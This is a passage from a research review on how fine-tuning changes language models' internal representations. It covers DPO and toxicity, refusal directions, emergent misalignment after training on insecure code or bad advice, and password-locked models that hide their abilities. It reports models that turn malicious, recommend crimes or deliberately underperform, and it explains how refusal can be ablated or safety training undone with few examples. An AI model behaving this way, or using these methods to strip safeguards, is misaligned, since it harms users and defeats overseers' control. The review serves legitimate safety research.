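Steering with a constant vector can't show what information a fine-tuned model computes differently for each input. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, studied this by copying part of a fine-tuned model's activations into its base model. The base model, Llama-3.1-8B, correctly answered 36.3% of questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with gaps of up to 95 months. After LoRA training on the smaller sums, where June plus four counts as 6 + 4 = 10, the best fine-tuned version answered 71.9% correctly.

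For every question, they subtracted the base model's activation at layer 18 from the fine-tuned model's. They then used a singular value decomposition to find the 16 directions along which the two differed most. If the columns of V are these directions, the patched activation is

VVᵀh_tuned + (I − VVᵀ)h_base.

This replaces the base model's activation along those 16 directions and leaves the other 4,080 dimensions alone. The researchers also tried replacing it with averages over related questions, to find out what information the directions carried:

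| What they put in the 16 directions | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 36.3% |
| The fine-tuned model's activation | 65.5% |
| Its average over questions with the same sum | 62.9% |
| Its average over questions with the same gap in months | 38.5% |

Replacing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The base model's later layers could therefore already use a clear representation of the sum, and fine-tuning mainly supplied a better one. Fine-tuning seems to have improved a representation the model already used rather than put an unused one to use.

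However, the design favours this conclusion. The LoRA update changed only layer 3, so every layer after the patch was identical in the two models and the experiment could not have found a new connection there. In other training runs, LoRA updates to single layers after about layer 14 hardly improved accuracy. Full fine-tuning of layers 16 to 31 fit the training questions perfectly but reached only 49.8% overall, compared with 62.7% for layers 0 to 15. Changing how later layers use the existing activations can therefore help, but improving the activations they receive generalises better.

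The experiment is also another example of a probe finding the wrong part of a change. Earlier work had found that the model represents numbers partly as positions on circles, such as one that repeats every ten numbers and so tracks the last digit. Fine-tuning made these circles more regular, but copying the regular circles for the starting month and the gap into the base model raised accuracy only to 37.3%. When Todd and colleagues trained another LoRA solely to make the circles more regular, without rewarding correct answers, it reached 73.3%. That training also improved the representation of the sum, which lay mostly outside the targeted circles.

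Fine-tuning can change many more directions. In a second task, the model had to learn to break lines of text at a fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters. The researchers had to copy 1,024 directions, a quarter of the residual stream, to recover about 68% of the improvement.

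## What preference and safety training do to unwanted behaviour

Much fine-tuning aims to stop a model from doing something it can already do, such as writing abuse or helping with a crime. The representations behind such behaviour affect the output before this training. Training could erase them, or leave them in place but make them quiet (rarely active) or inert (active without affecting the output). If they remain, later training could put them back to use.

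### Toxic neurons after DPO

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO makes GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters, less toxic. Each neuron i in a feed-forward block has an input vector kᵢ and an output vector vᵢ. Given the residual stream x, the block adds

Σ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = g(kᵢ·x),

where g leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into values just below zero.

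Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments, then looked for neurons whose output vectors pointed in a similar direction. Several of these vectors promote swear words or insults. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score was 0.453. Subtracting one of the vectors from the last layer's activations lowered the score to 0.305, so this direction already affected the model's output before DPO.

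DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations lowered the toxicity score to 0.208. Yet the weights hardly changed, and the toxic neurons' vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their originals. Instead, the residual stream entering these neurons shifted in a consistent direction. This reduced kᵢ·x and made the neurons less active, but the toxic directions could still affect the output.

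The shift came from tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers, most of them inactive on these prompts. If an inactive neuron has an activation of −0.1 and training moves its output vector by 0.001 in one direction, the neuron pushes the residual stream by 0.0001 in the opposite direction, because its activation is negative. Ten thousand such neurons together push it by 1, although no single weight has changed noticeably.

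Lee and colleagues also brought the toxicity score back to 0.458 without further training. They cite other work in which as few as 100 training examples undid a chat model's safety training. This fits the fast suppression and slow forgetting that Luo and colleagues found in small models. But quick restoration doesn't show which representation survived, because a chat model only has to treat harmful requests like any others to stop refusing them.

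### An effect spread over the whole network

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of the drop in toxicity comes from reducing the activation of toxic neurons. In four models that had not yet been trained with DPO, they set the 256 neurons most similar to the toxicity probe to their average activations after DPO. If those neurons explained the drop, this patch should have reproduced most of it.

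| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

Even in GPT-2, the model that Lee and colleagues studied, the toxic neurons account for less than half of DPO's effect on toxicity. This is compatible with the finding that toxicity can be restored after DPO. Restoring it shows that the model can still produce toxic text, but does not show that DPO worked mainly by reducing the activation of the most toxic neurons.

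In each model, the changes to 52 to 58% of neurons reduced activity along the probe's direction, while the changes to the rest increased it. Yang and colleagues sorted the first set into four groups, according to whether a neuron's output vector points toward or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. Patching all four groups produced 85 to 121% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The effect could exceed DPO's because the patch left out the neurons whose changes increased activity along the probe's direction. Patching those neurons instead raised toxicity.

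The grouping is mainly a way of sorting the changes, since the four groups together contain over half the network. But the experiment rules out a small set of neurons as the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues also found that they could match or beat DPO in all four models by changing the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each. DPO therefore reduces activity along a toxic direction without switching off many individual neurons, so a search for switched-off neurons would miss most of its effect.

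A consistent shift is what we would expect if the training pairs all contrast the same two tokens. Let h be the final activation, and let w_a and w_b be the vectors that convert it into logits for a preferred token a and a rejected token b. The normalising terms cancel, leaving

log p(a) − log p(b) = (w_a − w_b)·h.

The most efficient way to increase this preference is to move h along w_a − w_b, whatever the prompt. *MetaSteer* (2026), drawing on an argument by Raina and colleagues, notes that this does not imply a common direction if the tokens differ between examples. Toxicity data are probably closer than most preference data to the case where the tokens are the same, because many of the rejected tokens are similar.

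### Safety training and the null space

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024), a separate study from the counting experiments, examines how safety training separates unsafe requests from safe ones. The researchers trained small transformers on artificial instructions that combine an operation with something to perform it on. Whether an instruction was unsafe depended on the combination, just as "design" is safe with "a bicycle" but unsafe with "a bomb". The models first learned to follow every instruction, then to give one fixed response to the unsafe ones. The researchers compared three methods for this second stage: supervised training, DPO and unlearning. Unlearning directly lowers the probability of the unwanted response.

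The null space of a matrix is the set of vectors it maps to zero. If W is a layer's original weight matrix and n is in the null space of its transpose, then n·(Wx) = (Wᵀn)·x = 0 for every input x, so the original layer's output never has a component along n. Jain and colleagues found that the update ΔW from safety training mostly added components along such directions, which the original weights could not have produced, and did so mainly for unsafe inputs. The update barely changed the output for safe requests. In the deeper layers, safe and unsafe requests formed separate clusters.

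Even a random update would lie largely in the null space, because the matrix usually has several times as many outputs as inputs and so cannot reach most output directions. The update's direction is therefore less surprising than it sounds. A better comparison is the update from ordinary instruction training, which lay in the null space much less. Jain and colleagues also found causal evidence that the update produces the safety behaviour, by varying its strength with the weights W + αΔW. Raising α from 0 to 1 separated the clusters further, and values above 1 made the supervised model's refusals more robust without harming its performance on safe instructions.

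The original layer could not activate these directions, but the neurons that receive its output may well respond to them. If so, safety training uses directions that were inactive in that layer. These directions may not have represented anything before, so this is weaker evidence for recruitment than if training had activated an existing concept.

The study also suggests that safety training makes the details of unsafe requests affect the model's output less. Jain and colleagues measured how strongly the model's highest logit responds to small changes in the input. After safety training, this sensitivity fell for unsafe inputs and rose for safe ones. The fall was largest with DPO and unlearning. We would expect this from a model that gives every unsafe request the same answer. The details may still be present in the activations, but the researchers did not probe for them. The model could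 still carry out unsafe instructions, since some inputs that evaded the training produced unsafe answers. The activations for these inputs resembled those for safe requests, so ΔW hardly responded to them.

Two pairs of Llama models showed similar clusters, but each pair consisted of a base model and a finished chat model. The differences between them therefore reflect all of chat training, whereas the artificial experiments isolate the safety stage.

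### Did fine-tuning recruit refusal?

Models trained not to give harmful answers usually refuse instead, and the base model may or may not have had a representation of refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for one in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed candidate directions from average activations at different layers and token positions, then selected the one with the strongest effect on refusal. Ablating this direction greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones, such as a request to list the health benefits of yoga.

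Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what the direction represents. It could be refusal itself, or something like harm or danger that chat training has connected to refusal. A base model needs some representation of danger to predict ordinary text, so if the second reading is right, chat training may have recruited a representation the model already had.

Base models already refuse some requests. Given 100 harmful requests, the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests. Steering the base models along a refusal direction, taken from either the base or the chat model, raised their refusals of harmful requests above 88%. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating the direction nearly eliminated refusal. The direction therefore affected behaviour before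 chat training, which mainly strengthened it. The drift of refusal latents in Galichin and colleagues' study suggests that chat training may also have changed which existing directions contribute to refusal.

However, these "base" models may have learned refusal from other chat models. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining data may include its refusals, and developers sometimes add synthetic text or instruction examples to pretraining. LLaMA 1, whose data predate ChatGPT, also refused about half the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, unlike the long moral explanations of its chat version, Vicuna. Steering could make LLaMA 1 refuse more, but ablating the refusal direction found in either model did not noticeably reduce the refusals LLaMA 1 already gave. Ablating Vicuna's own direction did reduce Vicuna's refusals.

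We would expect this pattern if LLaMA 1 carried Vicuna's direction but made little use of it. The base model could turn the direction into a refusal but did not depend on it for its own refusals, and chat training then made it important. To confirm this, researchers would need to measure how active the direction was in LLaMA 1 and compare its effect with that of other directions. The evidence is also limited because LLaMA 1 was a weak model that sometimes just repeated the instruction, and the test counted refusals by looking for common phrases. So there is reasonable evidence that chat training strengthened refusal in two models, and suggestive evidence that it put an existing direction to use in a third.

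Later studies suggest that "the refusal direction" is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions differ, but steering along any of them has much the same effect. An SAE analysis suggests that the different kinds of refusal share a core set of latents, while other latents affect the style of the refusal. According to a review in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal.

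The second distinction matters here because a model can continue to represent a request as harmful even when something has suppressed its refusal. That representation then has little effect on whether the model refuses, though it may affect other parts of the answer.

### The search for a separate safety subspace

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) searched the weights of five Llama and Qwen models for a set of directions that safety training relies on and the model uses for nothing else. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version, and separately from those of a version they had fine-tuned only on safe responses. They took the strongest singular directions of each difference as a candidate safety subspace.

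They then fine-tuned the safer models further, on either mathematics problems or harmful responses, and kept only the part of the new update that lay in the candidate subspace. This part was no larger than the part in a random subspace of the same dimension, but it had more effect on behaviour. It made the mathematics updates more useful and the harmful updates more harmful, so the model seems to be generally sensitive to the candidate directions.

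In another experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data (20% of the total) and tried to remove the resulting harmful behaviour by deleting the part of the update in the candidate subspace. Harmfulness fell, but so did accuracy at mathematics. Deleting random directions reduced harmfulness about as quickly and lowered accuracy less. This is evidence against the idea that safety training had brought a large, dedicated region of the weights into use.

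The result seems to conflict with the discovery of a single direction that controls refusal. Ablating that direction changed scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most 1.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family that Arditi and colleagues studied. Refusal, at least, seems fairly separable. But the two studies measure different things. Ponkshe and colleagues compare subspaces by the overlap

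‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂),

where the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspaces, and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of dimensions. Suppose safe and harmful prompts each produce activations that vary along 50 directions, and 49 of these are the same. If the remaining two are perpendicular to each other and to the rest, the overlap is 49/50, or 0.98. A single direction could still separate the prompts perfectly. High overlap therefore makes it unlikely that safety occupies a region of its own, but it cannot exclude one important direction within a shared region.

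### How much of the evidence concerns RLHF

Very little of this evidence isolates the effect of full RLHF. Both toxicity studies used DPO. Jain and colleagues used supervised training, DPO and unlearning in their controlled experiments, and Ponkshe and colleagues used supervised training for their extra safety tuning. Some of the finished chat models, including Llama-2 Chat, had been through RLHF, but comparing them with their base versions cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of the supervised training before it. Arditi and colleagues classify seven of their 13 models as aligned by preference optimisation and the other six as aligned by fine-tuning alone. They found a refusal direction in both groups, so preference training does not seem to be necessary to produce a refusal direction.

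Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. They trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters using six methods, including DPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm traditionally used in RLHF. Crosscoders showed that all the methods kept most of the original features. DPO rotated many of the features it kept, and in two of the models it made preferred and rejected responses harder for a linear probe to distinguish. PPO largely preserved both the features and the probe's accuracy.

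This might mean that RLHF disturbs existing representations less than DPO does. But PPO also changed the models' average scores on a conversation benchmark by no more than 0.1 points out of 10, so it may have preserved their representations because it had little effect overall. The models were already instruction-tuned, the researchers used LoRA, and the data covered general preferences rather than a specific unwanted behaviour. The researchers also did not intervene on features to test which ones affected the output.

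DPO and RLHF may have somewhat different effects because DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, while RLHF also trains on whatever the model currently produces, including unusual responses that no dataset contains. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with fresh samples increased activity inside models, while DPO did not do so consistently. The paper suggests that exploration activates "dormant" circuits that supervised training had left underused. Greater activity fits that explanation, but it could equally come from circuits already in regular use. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to train copies of one model on the same preferences, one with DPO and one with RLHF, then steer both copies and the starting model along the directions that became more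 active.

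## How narrow training on bad answers produces broad misalignment

Safety training makes a chat model less likely to produce harmful text. A small amount of further training can reverse this, and the harm can spread well beyond the subject of the new data. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, answered with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including misogynistic remarks and statements of intent to destroy humanity. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

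Their main test asks eight open-ended questions, and another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, report that the rate of misaligned answers was about 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. All three were already chat models.

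### Bad advice, rewards and models without safety training

At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, together with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and the subtle errors had a slightly larger effect. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Training on correct answers did not cause misalignment. When the researchers mixed good and bad data, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad.

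The loss of safety training does not seem to explain broad misalignment. The researchers repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training and had never learned to refuse harmful requests. This version scored 7% for misalignment at the start, because of problems in a few narrow areas. After training on wrong answers, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version. Drake and Eberstadt reached a similar conclusion with Qwen2.5-32B. Fine-tuning the chat model on secure code moved its activations back toward the base model about as far as insecure code did, but the secure code did not cause misalignment.

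Reinforcement learning also produced the effect. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate advice or insecure code. Misalignment grew in many runs, and more so in a version of the model trained without safety data. In the supervised experiments, the wrong answers came from a model instructed to be wrong, so they might have carried other traces of that model's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes every answer itself and receives only a numerical reward. The researchers infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Some of these models also wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a character, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT".

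### Ten latents that control misalignment

To find what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE on the middle layer of its base model, using pretraining documents. The SAE has 2.1 million latents, 64 of which are active on each token. They applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose on 44 test prompts.

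The researchers then steered the original GPT-4o along each of the top 1,000 latents. They retested the 40 that caused the most misalignment, raising the steering strength as far as they could while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%. From these they selected ten that strongly control misalignment. Steering in the opposite direction along these ten latents made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

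The "toxic persona" latent had the strongest effect. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat data, it activates on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, especially those that ask the model to play an unscrupulous character. Steering GPT-4o along this latent makes the model answer like a comically evil villain. In the main comparison, the increase in the latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The increase sometimes appeared before behavioural tests detected a problem.

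Several of the other nine latents concern sarcasm. One is active on long passages of deliberately terrible advice, which is close to what the fine-tuning data contain. The toxic persona latent increases recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a satire latent can produce factual errors. No single latent reproduces the full pattern of misbehaviour in any of the fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning seems to activate a mixture of them.

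### Why the toxic persona direction was quiet

Steering the original GPT-4o along the toxic persona direction is enough to make it give malicious answers, so its later layers could already turn activity along that direction into misaligned text. Fine-tuning only had to make the direction active on ordinary requests.

In a second experiment that supports this, Wang and colleagues steered the original model along the latent, without changing any weights, and measured its loss on the fine-tuning data. The loss fell on all the incorrect-advice datasets and rose on almost all the correct ones. Activating the latent therefore helps the model predict the bad answers before any fine-tuning, so gradient descent can increase the latent's activity from the first step.

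Steering along a fully inert direction would leave the loss unchanged until training altered the later layers. The backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues found is closer to this case than the toxic persona direction is. The difference matters for safety testing because researchers could discover what the toxic persona direction does by steering the model before fine-tuning, but steering along an inert direction at that stage would have no effect.

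The direction has low activation only on ordinary requests. The base model presumably uses it to predict what the many villains in pretraining text will say next. Fine-tuning seems to have extended this existing mechanism to the assistant's own answers. However, because the SAE was trained on the base model, it biases the analysis towards explanations that involve existing directions.

The evidence that such directions are present but inactive is less clear for base models. Drake and Eberstadt computed a persona direction for Qwen2.5-32B by subtracting average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. The base model already represented the difference between the two kinds of answer, but steering it along the direction mostly made its text incoherent. They interpret this as a gap between what the base model represents and what it can express. That view is harder to fit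 with their other results. LoRA training on insecure code gave the base model a misalignment rate of 1.8%, and in a later run with recalibrated strengths, steering did make it give misaligned answers. The case for an inactive direction is therefore strong for GPT-4o as a chat model but unsettled for the pretrained model.

### Replications in open models

Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest training that still produces broad misalignment. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, they tested models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters and LoRA corrections as small as rank 1 in a single weight matrix. A rank-1 correction can only add multiples of one fixed vector to that matrix's output. Every other weight stays the same, so if the model becomes broadly misaligned, the rest of the network must already turn that vector into misaligned answers. This is good evidence for a quiet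 direction because training sets the vector's strength, whereas a researcher running a steering experiment might push the activations further than fine-tuning would.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the SAE analysis on four open-weight chat models. They trained one copy of each model on subtly harmful answers and another on good answers in the same field, then compared the two to cancel out changes due only to the subject. Only between 7% and 27% of the latents shifted, and a small fraction of these accounted for most of the total shift. Most of the 200 latents that rose or fell the most had no obvious connection with alignment. Among the rest, latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation became more active, while those for refusal and the assistant's identity became less active.

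The researchers chose 25 to 39 promising latents per model and steered the aligned copies along them. The table compares the best steering result that kept incoherent answers to at most 10% with the misalignment rates after fine-tuning on three fields.

| Model | Latents tested | Latents that caused misalignment | Highest rate from one latent | Rates after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 25.4–35.0% |
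| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 16.7–27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 22.9–27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 20.7–26.7% |

For comparison, they steered three of the models along latents drawn at random from the 200 that fine-tuning had shifted most. Steering along these latents produced an average of 0.2% misalignment or less, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the chosen latents. This is a fairer baseline than random vectors because fine-tuning had changed these latents too.

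How far a latent shifted did not predict how much misalignment it caused. Even when a latent could cause misalignment, the fine-tuned model did not reliably depend on it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, steering against the most powerful latent failed to re-align the fine-tuned models across all three fields. The pretrained models evidently carried those latents without using them, but fine-tuning may have relied mainly on other directions. Fine-tuning also worked partly by suppressing directions already in use. When Vetter and colleagues reactivated a latent for the assistant's role in Llama, misalignment after medical training fell from 22.9% to 1.7%.

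The form of the training data also matters. The latents that cause misalignment activate strongly on web pages about villains and domination, yet fine-tuning on such pages produced very little coherent misalignment. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same pages raised the rate to as much as 10.8%. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant, and that training on more text about villains would not be enough to do this.

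### One misalignment direction or several

Soligo and colleagues (2025) also computed a misalignment direction from differences in average activations. Steering an aligned model along this direction caused misalignment, and ablating it made many misaligned models more aligned. Directions from models trained on different data mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, which suggests that fine-tuning converges on a single representation.

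Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that this agreement may depend on how similar the datasets were. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Two directions with low similarity can still share a part that causes most of the misalignment, so they also ablated the directions. Ablating the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%. Ablating the insecure-code direction in the medical model raised the rate to 15.3%, which is hard to explain if both models rely on the same direction.

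Drake and Eberstadt found that the directions from four kinds of bad data partly overlap in Qwen2.5-32B. After they adjusted for the strong variation that all activations share, the directions had similarities of 0.03 to 0.27, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for repeated runs on insecure code. Much of the apparent agreement had come from the shared variation, and the adjustment lowered one pair's similarity from 0.57 to 0.04. Ablating a medical model's own direction reduced misalignment from 21% to 10%, while ablating a random direction or the insecure-code direction did not remove it.

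These models may still share some components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads in several misaligned models and found that three of the top five locations were the same in every model, though heads in the same location may do different things. Together, the results suggest that chat models have several normally inactive directions that can produce misalignment, and that the training data influence which ones fine-tuning activates.

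### Blocking the latents during training

If fine-tuning causes misalignment by activating certain latents, preventing their activation should prevent the misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They chose 20 latents that caused misalignment when they steered the original model and reduced it when they steered a misaligned one the opposite way. They then added a penalty to the training loss. For latents that rise with misalignment, it is

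λ · Σ max(0, z − z₀)²,

where z is the latent's activation in the model being trained, z₀ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original, and λ sets the strength. The penalty is zero unless the latent becomes more active than before. Latents that fall with misalignment have the same penalty in reverse.

Ordinary training on bad financial advice produced 40% misalignment. A moderate penalty on the 20 latents reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one reduced it to 2.8%, though 12% of answers became incoherent. Freezing the layers after the blocked one gave a similar reduction with little loss of coherence. Penalising the same 20 latents also worked for other kinds of bad data. Across six fields, a fairly strong penalty cut misalignment by 93%, while incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points. Penalising random latents, or those that had shifted most, worked much less well or not at all.

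The blocked models still learned to give the bad advice in their training data, with only a 4% relative drop in how often they did so. Narrow and broad misbehaviour can therefore largely be separated.

With more passes through the data, however, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze the later layers, so bypassing the block did not require changes there. When they replaced the blocked layer's activations with the original model's, the misalignment disappeared, which places its source at or before that layer. The test replaces all of the layer's activations, so it cannot identify which directions are responsible. A new search found more latents in the same layer that could control misalignment, and blocking them along with the first 20 kept the rate lower. The search tests latents partly by steering the original model,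 so at least some of the new ones were probably quiet directions too.

Training against a direction can also backfire. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice while steering it away from its persona direction. Once they stopped steering, its misalignment rate was about 50%, compared with 24% after ordinary training. Random steering did not increase the rate. In a simplified example of how this could happen, an activation of 3 fits the data best, but the researcher subtracts 2 throughout training. The weights must therefore learn to produce 5, and the activation rises to 5 when the subtraction stops. The penalty in *BLOCK-EM* avoids this because it acts on the activation that the weights produce.

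### Why training finds the broad solution

The persona latents help explain how a model becomes broadly misaligned, but not why training doesn't just teach it to write insecure code. Soligo and colleagues proposed an answer in 2026. In Drake and Eberstadt's summary, the broad solution reaches a lower loss than the narrow one. This is compatible with the persona explanation, because training can reduce the loss quickly by using a direction that already has a strong effect on the output, whereas a mechanism specific to insecure code has to develop during training.

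Drake and Eberstadt tested a version of this idea by training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and varying how much the weights could change. With LoRA at rank 1, 10.4% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 1.3% at rank 64. With full fine-tuning, the rate was about 0.3%, and the activations moved slightly away from the persona direction. They suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity for a separate insecure-code mechanism, so training uses the persona instead.

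Their measurements of the loss give only limited support to this explanation. At the start of training, a small step along the persona direction lowered the loss on insecure code at a rate of 0.52 and on secure code at a rate of 0.37, so about 70% of the benefit was unrelated to the flaws. The effect of rank also did not appear in smaller Qwen models. Bad medical advice caused about 22% misalignment even with full fine-tuning, and Wang and colleagues used full fine-tuning on GPT-4o throughout, including with insecure code. Recruitment therefore does not require low capacity, though low capacity may encourage it in some cases.

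Changing the training prompt provides better evidence that the assistant's apparent character matters. When Drake and Eberstadt told the model during training that the insecure code was for a legitimate security exercise, the chat model's misalignment rate fell from 4.75% to zero. The insecure answers were the same, but they no longer implied a malicious or careless assistant. The new prompt also reduced the share of insecure code the model later wrote from 28% to 10%, so part of the improvement may come from weaker learning of the narrow task.

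### Similarity to the training data

Li and colleagues propose instead that misalignment spreads according to how much a prompt resembles the training data. They collected 822 prompts from chatbot conversations and, using models that had not yet had the harmful training, measured how far each prompt's activation lay from the average activation on the training prompts. After training, the models gave more malicious answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Distance predicts the answer to a single prompt less well than this figure suggests, because they averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer. Still, the same comparison gave only −0.07 before training.

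Li and colleagues also instructed models to be evil, without training them. These models showed no consistent relationship between distance and malice, so the researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of a general evil persona.

The result counts against a persona that switches on equally for every prompt, but it fits well with fine-tuning that activates a quiet direction. In the two-layer network discussed earlier, training makes a quiet feature respond to inputs that resemble the training example, while the feature's effect on the output comes from pretraining. Similarly, a prompt's distance from the training data could determine how active the persona direction is, and the direction would determine what the answer looks like. An instruction to be evil applies to every prompt, so there is no reason to expect the same pattern from it. Measuring the persona latents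 separately on near and distant prompts would test this explanation directly.

### How quickly the misalignment disappears

Wang and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o by training it on insecure code, then trained it on secure code. About 120 secure examples reduced its misalignment to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with code.

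We would expect fast recovery if the new training only has to make a direction less active. But Luo and colleagues showed in small models that training can suppress a behaviour long before it removes the representations behind it. Recovery was also incomplete in GPT-4o. After training on health advice, the toxic persona latent stayed above its original level, and the model still wrote insecure code more often than the version trained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 training steps.

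The eight standard questions may also miss misalignment that remains after further training. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments in which general tests no longer detected the misalignment after later training on harmless data, but it persisted on prompts that resembled the original training data. A developer who re-aligns a model this way would therefore need to test it on prompts like the ones that misaligned it.

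## Dormant behaviours that later fine-tuning brings out

Researchers can also study what fine-tuning brings out by planting a behaviour in a model. They then know that the model contains the behaviour, and can measure how often it appears before and after further training.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model if it did not. They then fine-tuned these locked models on good answers to prompts without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. One example cannot teach a model to program, so the locked model must already have had the ability. Fine-tuning on answers from Llama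 7B, a weaker model, also made the locked models better than Llama 7B.

The password brings out the ability without changing any weights, so whatever represents the ability can still affect the model's output, even though it normally doesn't. But the models had this ability before the researchers locked it, much as the small models in the counting experiments could count before fine-tuning suppressed the result. A harder test is whether fine-tuning can bring out a behaviour that the model has never shown.

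### A character with two behaviours

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, planted behaviours of this kind in two chat models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B. They first trained the models to predict the text of documents about an invented character with two behaviours. One character, Ducky, explains science like a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends. Another loves owls and acacia trees, and a third is fascinated by quantum physics and wants to conquer humanity. They then fine-tuned the models with LoRA on questions and answers that showed only the first of the character's two behaviours, such as Ducky's way of explaining science.

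The models then also showed the second behaviour in 23% to 93% of their answers, depending on the character and the model. The rate was 0% after either stage alone. Each rate comes from 100 answers, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of a few percent, but not with one of 23%. Two other AI judges scored the same answers and found the same pattern.

The table shows how often Qwen3.5-9B displayed the second behaviour under other conditions. After both stages of training, its rates ranged from 49% to 93%.

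| Condition | Acacia trees | Conquering humanity | Discouraging friendships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning on a similar behaviour | 0% and 9% | 0% and 10% | 0% and 4% |
| Documents, then a prompt for the first behaviour | 56% | 47% | 45% |
| Documents, then steering towards the first behaviour | up to 60% | up to 90% | up to 70% |

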